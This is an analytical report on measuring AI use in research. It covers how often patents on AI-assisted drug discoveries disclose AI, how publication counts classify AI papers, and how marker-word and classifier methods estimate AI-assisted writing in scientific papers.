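To measure how often applicants mention AI, a researcher has to identify, without using the patent text, patents on inventions that AI probably helped produce. Rai's team did this for drug discovery. They started with 508 companies that an investment database linked to AI and drug discovery, and kept the 28 that had at least three patents and marketing that suggested they relied exclusively on AI to find drugs. They added 12 more from an earlier review of companies with drugs in clinical trials, then read the US patents of all 40, except patents on software and AI systems.

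As of December 2023, the companies held 135 patents on molecules, formulations and methods of treatment. Only 4 mentioned AI use anywhere. The *disclosure rate* is the share of AI-assisted inventions whose patents mention AI use. If AI had helped with all 135 inventions, this rate would be about 3%.

The companies may have exaggerated. If AI had helped with only half of the inventions, the same 4 mentions would imply a disclosure rate of about 6%. If it had helped with a fifth of them, the rate would be about 15%. So unless the companies' marketing was almost entirely false, most of those that used AI did not say so. Applying the figure elsewhere would be risky because drug patents often protect a molecule that chemists can describe fully without saying how it was found. The sample also predates most of the chatbot boom.

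### Comparing the patents of AI companies with others

Because the patents do not reveal AI use, research on "AI-derived" inventions has to start from companies. For *What Patents on AI-Derived Drugs Reveal* (*Science*, 2025), Janet Freilich and Rai collected 77 granted patents on compounds from 116 companies that marketed themselves as AI drug developers. They wanted to know whether AI developers test their molecules less before patenting them. According to IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, they matched each patent with a random patent on a small-molecule compound, owned by a non-AI company in the same USPTO size class. The two patents also had to come from the same law firm and be dated within two years of each other.

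| What the patents contained | AI companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any tests in living animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Tests of how the body absorbs and processes the drug, or of toxicity | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation of the drug | 1% | 14% |

(Duke Law School gives the 23% and 47% as shares of companies. That reading does not fit 77 patents from 116 companies, so IPKat's version, in which they are shares of patents, is more likely to be right.)

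Freilich and Rai concluded that AI companies are patenting molecules too early. They argued that a molecule that has had little testing may be hard to license, while its patent discourages others from working on it, so a useful drug could go undeveloped. They suggested stricter standards for granting patents and more disclosure of computational testing.

IPKat accepts the study's matching of patents but not its conclusion. Patent law does not require animal tests, and more than half of the matched patents had none either. Tests in human cells can be more informative than tests in a mouse that lacks key features of the disease. Small biotechnology companies and universities have long filed early to attract investment, while large drug companies wait so that their patents expire later. A company that wants to license a drug will look at all the data its owner has, most of which may not be in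 the patent. IPKat also notes that AI companies listed about as many compounds per patent as the others, which would be unexpected if they were patenting indiscriminately. It adds that the study does not show that AI companies filed earlier.

IPKat's objections seem strong against the claim that these patents block drug development. That claim would need evidence about what later happened to the molecules. The difference in testing remains, but AI may not be causing it. AI companies may have less money or expertise for animal work, and the USPTO's size classes are too coarse to rule this out, since a "small" company can have up to 500 employees.

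The matched companies may also have used AI, as Freilich and Rai acknowledge, which would hide part of any real effect. Suppose that AI helped with 80% of the AI companies' inventions and 20% of the others, and that AI alone explained the difference in animal testing. The two groups would then differ by only 60 percentage points in AI use, so the observed gap of 24 points would imply a gap of 40 points (24 / 0.6) between inventions made with AI and those made without it. Nobody knows the real percentages. The study therefore compares companies that advertise AI with companies that do not, and only indirectly compares AI with other ways of finding drugs.

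Later work has the same limitation. *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, by Freilich and Rai, found in preliminary results that the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than the comparison drugs. *Structural characteristics and evolutionary trajectories of knowledge recombination*, a study of Chinese drug developers, started from a trade publication's list of 92 AI companies and collected 494 patents from 58 of them.

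### From mentions to actual use

Suppose an analyst searches a large set of patents and finds that 5% mention AI as a tool that helped with the invention. How many of the inventors actually used it? Write *s* for the true share of patents where AI helped, *d* for the disclosure rate, and *e* for the rate of empty mentions among the rest. Patents with real AI help contribute *s* × *d* to the share of mentions, and the others contribute (1 − *s*) × *e*. The share that mentions AI, *m*, is the sum:

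m = s·d + (1 − s)·e

Solving for *s* gives:

s = (m − e) / (d − e)

If *m* is 5%, *e* is 2% and *d* is 10%, then *s* is 3/8, or 37.5%. Out of 1,000 patents, AI would have helped with 375, and a tenth of those applicants would say so, which gives 37.5 mentions. Of the other 625 patents, 2% would mention AI anyway, adding 12.5 mentions for a total of 50, or 5%. If half of the applicants who used AI disclosed it, rather than a tenth, the same 5% would mean that AI had helped with only 6.25% of the patents.

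| Disclosure rate (*d*) | No empty mentions (*e* = 0) | *e* = 2% | *e* = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 25% | 16.7% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% | 6.25% | 2.2% |

If 5% of patents mention AI help, the table's figures for the true share of AI-assisted patents range from 2.2% to 50%, so the count of mentions is nearly useless without separate estimates of *d* and *e*. Mentions are even less informative if the disclosure rate, *d*, is as low as the 3% that Rai's sample suggests. With *e* at 2%, *m* would be 2% if AI helped with no inventions and 3% if it helped with all of them, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in *m* would move the estimate of *s* by ten percentage points.

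The trend in mentions can mislead as well as the level. A constant bias would not hide a rise in AI use, but the disclosure rate, *d*, may change. In the earlier case, where AI helped with 37.5% of inventions and *d* was 10%, mentions would rise from 5% to 8.75% without anyone using more AI if the USPTO's friendlier guidance persuaded twice as many AI users to disclose it. A few court decisions against AI-assisted patents could have the opposite effect. If applicants stay silent mostly out of habit, *d* will probably change slowly, but if they stay silent out of fear, it could change suddenly whenever the law does, and this could be mistaken for a change in how much inventors use AI.

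### When AI writes the application

AI can also draft a patent application for an invention that people made without it, and a chemist can find a compound with AI but have an attorney write the application. Only AI's help with the invention is relevant to how much of the research AI does, but AI drafting can change the number of applications.

Australia may offer an early example. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), by the patent attorney Mark Summerfield, counts provisional applications, which are cheap first filings that secure a date. From January to October 2025, people and companies without an attorney filed 2,563 of them, up from 993 in the same months of 2024 and 174% above the average of the previous five years. For the first time since at least 1995, these self-filed applications outnumbered attorney-filed ones,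 which fell only slightly, from 2,456 to 2,416. Most of the self-filers were new to the system or had not filed for years, and one person filed 48 applications.

Summerfield can think of no plausible explanation except generative AI. The timing and the fact that attorneys lost little business support this, but there is no direct proof yet in the applications themselves. Provisional applications normally stay unpublished, and most of the self-filed full applications were not yet public. Summerfield looked for recent published applications that AI seemed to have written and found none. He also says he cannot tell whether the filers used AI only to describe their own ideas or also to come up with ideas.

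The extra filings, about 1,600 above the earlier average, are therefore weak evidence about research. Many will disappear. Summerfield found in 2017 that over 90% of self-filed provisional applications led to nothing further. Patent examiners may not filter out all the rest. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that when researchers asked AI tools to describe technologies that nobody has yet made to work, the tools produced credible but wrong or speculative descriptions, which were often good enough for the current level of examination. AI could therefore increase the number of applications, and even of patents, just by making applications easier to write. Large companies may benefit too, and Summerfield suspects AI contributed to SoftBank's surge in filings.

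### Asking applicants directly

The Swiss patent office (IPI) ran a survey on AI and patents from 26 August to 31 October 2026, while Singapore's patent office asked people there many of the same questions. IPI's *Artificial Intelligence and Patents* (2026) asks respondents whether they use AI in R&D, in searching for earlier inventions, in drafting patents and in dealing with patent offices. They can answer "yes", "no" or "to a limited extent" for each. This separates AI-assisted invention from AI-assisted drafting, which the Australian figures cannot do. Respondents can also describe what people and AI each do in their research, and what applicants should have to disclose about the AI they used.

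The law remains unsettled outside the simplest cases. In one hypothetical case, an AI system ranks 10,000 molecules, and researchers use their own judgement to choose three for testing. The IPI asks whether choosing them makes the researchers inventors.

However, the survey cannot show what share of inventors use AI. It is an open call to attorneys, companies, academics and others, so people with strong views or a lot of experience of AI are probably more likely to reply. The form has a field for the respondent's name, and third parties may later request access to the answers, so a company worried about its patents has some reason to be careful here too. The questions also cover an organisation's habits rather than particular inventions, and a company that answers "yes" for R&D may have used AI on one project or on all of them. To estimate *s* and *d*, the offices would have to draw a random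 sample of patents, ask their inventors confidentially whether AI had helped with each one, and compare the answers with what the patents contain.

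## What do publication counts show about AI as a research method?

Scientific papers ought to reveal more about AI use than patents do, because scientists have to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. If they used a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to count the cells in an experiment, they should report it in the methods section. Yet estimates of the share of papers that use AI range from below 1% to above 10%. The estimates differ mainly in which part of a paper analysts search, which papers they include, and whether they count papers that only mention AI.

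### One paper, several verdicts

Suppose the cancer laboratory publishes a paper on its compound. The methods section explains that a neural network counted dividing cells in microscope images, but the abstract reports only that the compound slowed tumour growth. The introduction mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, although the laboratory did not use it.

*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) counts a paper if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI terms. The researchers started the list with a few obvious terms, such as "machine learning", and used a large collection of AI papers to find words that appear in similar contexts. Experts then removed ambiguous terms such as "ML", which can also mean millilitre. The aim was to find all "engagement" with AI, including building it, using it and criticising it, so an essay on the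 ethics of AI in cancer care would count. The method would miss a laboratory paper that used AI if its abstract contained none of the listed terms.

A search by subject code would also miss the paper. Databases such as OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, assign topics to each paper from its title and abstract, and this one would probably get topics in cancer research. A paper that introduced a new neural network for reading scans might get one topic in radiology and another in computer vision. Searching by code is therefore more likely to find papers about AI than papers that only use it. Analysts often use the codes for a different purpose, to exclude computer science papers.

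A trained classifier can find AI papers that use unexpected vocabulary, but most classifiers also read only titles and abstracts. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) use one in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* to remove false matches from a keyword search. They then sort the remaining papers by whether they develop AI methods, adapt AI to a problem in another field, apply an existing model as a tool, or only discuss AI. They drop the discussion papers before counting adoption. The laboratory's paper would belong in the tool group if its abstract had mentioned the network.

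The remaining option is to have a language model look for methods. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) had a model copy out the sentences in each abstract that described methods, list those methods and label each as AI or not. This removes many papers that only discuss AI, but it still misses methods that the abstract leaves out. When the team applied a similar procedure to the methods sections of about 348,000 *PLOS ONE* articles, it found AI in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% from the abstracts alone. They think 7.6% is too high for science as a whole, since *PLOS ONE* favours quantitative work, and they did not check the full-text results for false positives. Even so, the gap suggests that counts based on abstracts miss a lot of AI use.

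| Method | AI named only in the methods section | AI tool named in the abstract | Review article about AI in cancer research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in abstracts | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| Subject codes | Missed | Probably missed | Probably counted |
| Classifier reading titles and abstracts | Missed | Probably counted | Counted unless a later step removes it |
| Language model seeking methods in abstracts | Missed | Counted | Usually excluded |
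| Language model reading methods sections | Counted | Counted | Usually excluded |

Searching the whole text creates the opposite problem, because it also finds passing mentions like the one of AlphaFold. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) classified the text around each citation of a foundation model, a large pretrained model that people can reuse for many tasks. They found that counting every paper that cites such a model overstates actual use by 160%, meaning that 26 papers cited a model for every 10 that used one.

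Searching for model names can also overcount AI use, because a name may have another meaning or a paper may mention a model without using it. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full texts for named language models, including SOLAR, a word that appears mostly in papers about sunlight. Dunivin therefore trained one classifier to check that an ambiguous name refers to a language model and another to check that the authors used the model. In a sample of 1,500 passages used to train the second classifier, 26% did not describe the authors using the model.

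### From 2% to 8%, and after

The figures policymakers are most likely to see come from the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026), which puts the share of papers engaged with AI at about 2% in 2015 and 8% in 2022. The *Outlook* takes these figures from Duede and colleagues, who give "nearly 9%" for 2022, and presents them as evidence of AI adoption. But the figures cover 20 fields, including computer science, and count papers that develop AI or object to it as well as papers that use it.

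Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from the year before. They made up 6.8% of the natural science papers in the Web of Science database. Earth science had the highest share, at 8.8%, followed by the life sciences at 6.5% and the physical sciences at 5.8%. All of these shares were below 1% in 2010. Stanford HAI also calls these publications "AI-mentioning papers", so the count probably includes some that discuss AI without using it.

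Both sources show steep growth in AI, but they cover different fields and search different databases. The difference between one source's 8% for 2022 and the other's 6.8% for 2025 therefore doesn't indicate a decline.

| Source | What counts as AI | Papers covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | An AI term in the abstract | 20 fields, including computer science | Nearly 9% in 2022 |
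| Castro-Torres and colleagues | An AI method described in the abstract | Works that report any method | In 2024: physical sciences and engineering 10.7%, life sciences 4.4%, health sciences 3.8%, social sciences and humanities 2.8% |
| Trišović and colleagues | Use or customisation of a cited foundation model | All fields | 0.06% in 2016, 1.5% in 2024 |
| Stanford HAI | "AI-related" | Natural sciences | 6.8% in 2025 |

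The averages combine fields with very different rates of AI use. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 23.5% of computer science works in 2024 and 10% of those in neuroscience, but in under 1% of those in education. Trişović and colleagues found their highest share, 38%, in linguistics. Castro-Torres and colleagues' percentages exclude works that report no method, so they are somewhat higher than shares of all papers would be. Trişović and colleagues' overall figure is low partly because it omits networks that laboratories build and train for themselves.

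Dunivin's data run to June 2026 and suggest that much of the recent growth is in research about AI. Of the papers that used a language model in 2023, 55.1% used models from only one family, such as GPT. By the first half of 2026, the share had dropped to 35.7%. Papers that use several families often compare them, so Dunivin treats the number of families as a crude way to separate research on AI from research that applies it. If that is roughly right, nearly two-thirds of the 2026 papers that used a language model were about AI.

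Raw totals exaggerate the trend further. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the number of papers in the *Nature* family of journals that refer to AI rose more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. That figure includes papers that study AI, papers that use it as a tool and papers that only mention it in passing. It would also rise if the journals published more papers overall.

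### 41 million papers

The best-known study of AI as a research tool avoids part of this confusion by leaving out computer science and mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

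They needed examples of AI papers to train a classifier, but labelling enough of them by hand would have taken a long time. Instead they used the place of publication:

1. They took papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences that also belonged to one of the six disciplines, and treated these as AI papers. A random 1% of the remaining papers served as examples of non-AI papers.
2. They trained two language models on these examples, one to read titles and the other to read abstracts, and averaged the two scores.
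3. They used the result to find more journals and conferences that published mostly AI papers, and trained the models again on this larger set.

To check the classifier, 12 people with experience in AI research labelled 1,320 papers without seeing its answers. Three of them judged each paper, and the majority decided. They agreed almost perfectly. Measured against their labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and would be 0.875 if both were 87.5%.)

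This check is better than those in most studies in this area, but it has two weaknesses. First, the classifier flagged only 0.75% of the 41.3 million papers. At that rate, a random sample of 1,320 would contain about ten AI papers, which is too few to measure accuracy well, and adding more AI papers could inflate the accuracy score, as in the patent test by Fang and colleagues. Second, the experts judged whether each paper was "an AI paper", which is easier than deciding what AI did in the research. The people who labelled abstracts for Castro-Torres and colleagues had to sort individual methods into AI and non-AI, and agreed only about 75% of the time. One hard case was elastic net, a form of regression that some people call machine learning and others statistics. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the most common "AI methods" include principal component analysis, a standard way to condense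 data with many variables.

The 0.75% is an average over 45 years, so it is a poor guide to the present. Between 1980 and 2025, the AI share of papers rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology, and this growth is more informative than the average.

Scientists who had published AI papers published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists among them took an expected 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for other junior scientists. AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average, with junior scientists making up most of the difference. This could mean that AI was doing work that doctoral students used to do, but it could equally mean that people use AI most in computational projects, which need fewer people than clinical trials do.

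For science as a whole, the results look less favourable, because AI papers seem to cover a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. After many repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different measure. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among other papers.

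So AI papers do seem to cluster. Hao and colleagues go further than the evidence when they say that AI is shrinking the range of topics scientists study. They compared AI papers with other papers from the same disciplines, and a narrow group of papers can be added to a broad literature without narrowing it. The range would shrink only if scientists gave up other topics to work with AI. That may be happening, since AI papers are more common on topics with plentiful data, but comparing the two groups cannot establish it.

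### Would these scientists have done well anyway?

The figure of 3.02 times as many papers does not by itself show that using AI increases output. Scientists who take up AI early may have better funding, stronger computing skills or more ambition, and any of these could help them publish more without AI.

There is also a purely statistical reason to expect a gap. Hao and colleagues class anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper and AI had no effect on anyone's output, a scientist with 3 papers would have about a 2% chance of having at least one AI paper, while a scientist with 30 would have about a 20% chance. The AI group would therefore have more papers per scientist on average, even though AI had not increased anyone's output.

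Hao and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching. They compared 11,019 scientists who first published with AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never published with AI. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year. In the equivalent comparison for output, AI users published 10% more papers. The results were similar for scientists who first published with AI in their fifth year.

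A gain of 10% is much smaller than a factor of three, which suggests that most of the original gap came from differences in who uses AI. Even the 10% may be too high. The comparison group includes only people who never published with AI, including in later years, so those who went on to write many papers were less likely to qualify. A fairer comparison would include everyone who had not used AI by the third year, whatever they did afterwards. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

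### The AI that nobody names

All these counts depend on authors naming what they used. A postdoc might ask a chatbot to find earlier studies, fix a script or suggest the next experiment, and the paper need not mention any of it, though the wording may show traces. Dunivin even removes authors' statements about their use of AI before counting, because only 9% of the 150 statements checked by hand described a model as a scientific instrument or an object of study. Most described tasks such as preparing the manuscript, searching the literature and writing code.

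Trišović and colleagues defend the focus on named models by arguing that a paper should contain everything readers need to interpret and replicate the results, so whatever authors leave out was probably less important. This focus is reasonable for studying how AI shapes findings, but it works badly for measuring how much of the labour AI does. Desk work takes up half of the imagined laboratory's 100 days, and readers can replicate an experiment without knowing that a chatbot proposed it.

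In Castro-Torres and colleagues' *PLOS ONE* data, AI methods appeared in 5.6% of full texts and 1.1% of abstracts up to 2019, and in 12.4% and 4.6% in 2020–2024. AI use therefore roughly doubled according to the full texts but quadrupled according to the abstracts, apparently because authors who used AI became keener to advertise it. Counts based on abstracts may thus have understated the level of AI use while overstating its growth. Castro-Torres and colleagues had expected authors to mention AI less often in abstracts as it became routine, which has not happened so far. If it does, abstract counts could start to understate growth.

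Even a perfect count of the papers that use AI would measure only how widely it is used, not how much of the work it does. Suppose that AI really was used in 6.8% of papers. If each of them resembled the laboratory's paper, where a network did cell counts that would have taken a person 2 of the 100 days, AI would be doing about 0.14% of all the work. If AI did all the desk work in those papers, its share would be 3.4%, but the count would be the same.

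## How is AI-assisted writing detected, and why do the estimates disagree?

Language models use certain words more often than human authors do, so papers that a chatbot drafted or edited tend to contain more of them. Analysts use this to estimate how many papers had AI help with the writing, including those whose authors never mention it. Their estimates for papers published in 2025 range from 12% to 77%, and one reaches 89% for December alone. Much of the disagreement arises because some methods count a paper if a chatbot touched up a few sentences, while others count it only if a chatbot seems to have written a whole passage.

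### Counting excess words

Analysts call the telltale words *marker words*. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found them without asking a model to write anything. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to 15.1 million English abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers:

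1. For each word and year, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once.
2. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to predict the word's share in 2024.
3. They compared the prediction with the actual share. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted. "Delves" was still rare, but 28 times as common as predicted.
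4. They sorted the words with the largest excess by hand into content words and style words. During the Covid pandemic nearly all of them were content words, such as "respiratory". In 2024 nearly all were style words, 379 in total, and two-thirds of these were verbs.

If only AI can explain the excess uses of "potential", at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts went through a language model. Combining words raises this minimum to 13.4% for ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", and to 13.6% for a separate set of 291 rare words. The team reported the average, 13.5%.

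That figure is out of date because it describes 2024. It was a minimum even for that year, since it didn't count AI-edited abstracts that contained none of the chosen words. Two members of the team and a new colleague have since worked on a method that gives an estimate of 31% for 2024 abstracts, in a somewhat different set of papers.

### From one word to 89% of papers

The newer method comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Let *β* be the share of texts written with AI help, which is the unknown. Let *q* be the share of all texts that contain a certain marker word, *p_human* the share among texts written without AI, and *p_LLM* the share among texts written with it. Then

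q = (1 − β)·p_human + β·p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides gives q − p_human = β·(p_LLM − p_human), so

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Analysts can observe *q*, and they can predict p_human from the years before ChatGPT. They don't know p_LLM, but it cannot be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

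The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The older method subtracts the second figure from the first, so it puts the share of AI-assisted abstracts at 17% or more. The new formula raises that floor to 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and subtraction leaves those out. The true share could be much higher. If 75% of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word, the share would be 0.17 / 0.42, or about 40%.

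The formula therefore works best with a marker that appears in almost every AI-assisted text. No single word does, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted texts that contained at least one word from a set. They formed each set from all of the 379 style words below a given frequency cut-off, and calculated the bound for various cut-offs. They discarded bounds with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the highest of the rest.

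The estimate depends heavily on the set of marker words. For the same December abstracts, the word "these" gives 25%, the 200 rarest markers give 11%, and the best set gives 68%. Full papers have more room for marker words, and there the best set gives 77% for all of 2025 and 89% for December. Nearly every text contained a word from the best set, so p_LLM had to be close to 1, and Holzwarth and colleagues therefore treat the result as an estimate rather than just a minimum.

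There is a price for this precision, which is easier to see if the formula counts the texts *without* a marker word:

β ≥ 1 − (1 − q) / (1 − p_human)

To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words. The share of papers containing none of these words fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. If human writing had stayed as it was in 2022, the lower bound on the share of AI-assisted papers would be 1 − 5/17, or 71%. (Holzwarth and colleagues report 68% because they extended the earlier trend.) If 90% of papers would have contained at least one of the words in 2025 even without AI, rather than the 83% seen in 2022, the bound would be 1 − 5/10, or 50%. An error of seven percentage points in the predicted share would therefore change the bound by 21 points.

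The team also tested the method on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, which nobody can observe in real data after 2022.

### Mixing human and machine sentences

Another way to deal with p_LLM is to measure it, by having a language model write scientific text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, did this for 1.1 million preprints and journal articles from January 2020 to September 2024:

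1. They took paragraphs written before ChatGPT, had a language model reduce each to an outline, and then had it write a new paragraph from the outline. This produced human and AI text with almost the same content.
2. For each word, they calculated the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contained it.
3. They treated the sentences in new papers as a mixture, with an unknown fraction *α* from AI and the rest from people.
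4. They found the value of *α* that made the observed sentences most probable.

For a single word, the equation for *β* above also gives *α*. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in new papers, then *α* is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. Using the full vocabulary makes the estimate much less noisy.

Liang and colleagues estimated that by September 2024, AI had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% of those in mathematics abstracts. Their method was off by less than 3.5 percentage points on test mixtures containing up to 25% AI text. An error of that size would be small relative to the computer science estimate but large relative to the mathematics one. The method also gave an estimate of 2.5% for mathematics in November 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the last day of that month, so about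 a third of the September 2024 figure for mathematics may be false positives.

The results also depend on which model and instructions the analysts use in step 1. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams applied mixture methods to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%.

### Classifying single passages

Word frequencies describe a collection of papers, but an editor cannot use them to identify which ones a chatbot helped to write. A classifier tries to identify those papers. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (She, 2026) used Pangram, a neural network trained to recognise AI text, on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals. Pangram divides a paper into overlapping windows of several hundred words and scores each one. With the Methods sections removed, it classed at least one window as AI-written in 12.4% of papers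 in 2025. Only 6 of 5,077 papers seemed to be AI-written throughout.

False alarms seem rare. The detector flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. It also checked 18 other 2025 papers by the senior authors of the six AI-written ones and classed only two as fully human. Random errors would be unlikely to cluster in the same laboratories.

It is harder to say how much AI-written text the detector misses. In one test, several models rewrote the abstract, introduction or discussion of ten human-written papers. The detector recognised every section from three of the models, but classed only 7 of 10 abstracts from a brand-new version of ChatGPT as fully AI-written. Because these were all complete rewrites, the test doesn't show how well the detector works when a chatbot polishes a paragraph that a person wrote, which may be a much more common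 use.

### Why the figures for 2025 differ

Two more estimates fall between She's and that of Holzwarth and colleagues. Siler, in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), scored 7.3 million articles from four publishers by how often they used 228 marker words. He estimated that language models had influenced 57% of articles in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Saad and Ting, in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), counted marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers relative to each paper's length. They used 392 papers whose authors had declared help from a model to learn what AI-assisted astronomy writing looks like. They estimated that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026 were written with a model's help.

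| Source | Texts | What counts | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | AI vocabulary anywhere in the paper | 77% (89% in December) |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Random 255-word passages from those papers | AI vocabulary in the passage | 36% (40% in December) |
| Siler | Articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS | A higher rate of marker words than before ChatGPT | 57% |
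| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers | A rate of marker words like that in papers with declared AI help | 54% |
| She | Papers from 13 biomedical journals | At least one passage classed as AI-written | 12.4% |

*Unit of text.* The first two rows use the same papers and the same formula. In December 2025, 89% of papers contained AI vocabulary somewhere, but only 40% of random passages did. So even if about 90% of papers had AI help, most of their text may have been written without it. AI use also varies by section. The estimate for a 255-word passage is 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections. The unit of text cannot explain the low figure from She, though, who also counted a whole paper if any passage qualified.

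*Corpus.* The mix of countries and journals affects every average. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 2025 run from 28% of papers from the United Kingdom to 85% of those from South Korea. She found a similar ranking at a much lower level:

| Country | Holzwarth and colleagues | She |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 32% |
| China | 82% | 26% |
| United States | 39% | 7.4% |

Within each country the two estimates still differ by a factor of roughly three to five, so nationality explains little of the gap. She's journals are more selective than most, which must explain some of it. In 2024, Kobak and colleagues found a lower bound of only 7% for journals like *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, against 21% for the publisher MDPI. But even 7% is well above She's result, which was almost no AI text in papers from 2022 to 2024.

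Counts of published papers may also understate AI use in submitted manuscripts. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) describes a study that used Pangram to score 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science*. Manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published.

Siler counts marker words in full papers, as do Holzwarth and colleagues, but they use different thresholds for identifying AI use. As Holzwarth and colleagues describe it, Siler's method compares the distributions of marker-word rates before and after 2022 and attributes the part that no longer overlaps to AI. They consider Siler's 57% estimate too low because an author who previously used few marker words could use AI and still stay within the normal human range.

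Different formulas can give very different estimates for the same texts. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, studied 398,296 abstracts written in Korean. For January to August 2026, subtracting the predicted share of abstracts with a marker word from the actual share gave a floor of 33.0% for AI-assisted writing, while Holzwarth and colleagues' method gave 72.1%.

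The main reason for She's low figure is probably that Pangram flags passages that read as if AI generated them, whereas a marker-word count can register edits to a few words. She did find more windows with intermediate scores in 2025 than before, and suggests that people had revised text that AI had drafted.

It is less clear how much ordinary editing contributes to the marker-word estimates. When Liang and colleagues had a model proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point. Lee gave models 100 Korean abstracts from 2019, of which 9% contained a verb meaning "suggest". After one company's models polished the abstracts, the share was 10% or 11%. When models were asked to rewrite them freely to submission standard, it was 23% to 27%, close to the 22% in real abstracts from 2026. These tests suggest that light editing adds few marker words, and that the higher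 estimates mostly reflect drafting and heavy rewriting.

The astronomy papers point the other way. Nearly all authors who declared AI help said they used it for grammar, clarity or language, yet their papers used marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the earlier rate. Perhaps chatbots rewrite more than authors ask them to, or perhaps authors describe heavy rewriting as editing. Either way, a paper with many marker words could have begun as a complete human draft. Classifier studies may have the same problem. According to Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, two researchers who ran a detector on over a million papers acknowledged that they could not reliably tell polishing from generation.

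### Testing the assumptions

Lee sets out what has to be true before an excess of marker words can count as a minimum for AI use:

- Without AI, each word would have continued along its earlier trend.
- The excess does not come from writing that no model touched.
- One abstract adds at most one to the count for each word, however often it uses the word.

The third holds automatically, because the method only records whether a word is present. The other two are open to doubt.

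Lee tested the trend assumption on years before ChatGPT, when the estimate should be zero. For predictions up to four years ahead, the floor from sets of words never exceeded 2.9 percentage points. Kobak and colleagues found that from 2013 to 2019 no word in their data exceeded its predicted frequency by more than one percentage point. A result of 20% or 30% is therefore very unlikely to come from ordinary drift in vocabulary.

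The higher estimates are more fragile because they depend on small differences among words that nearly every paper contains. Saad and Ting applied Holzwarth and colleagues' formula to the full text of their astronomy papers. It gave 47% for marker words, but it also gave 51% for ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "temperature", which should have given roughly zero. They attribute this to papers getting longer. The median length rose from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word.

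If biomedical papers have grown in a similar way, 77% and 89% could be too high. The results for passages of fixed length avoid this problem. In December 2025 they were 67% for abstracts and 68% for Discussion sections. Since AI help in either part counts as AI help for the whole paper, about two-thirds is a safer minimum for that month than 89%, if the trend assumption holds.

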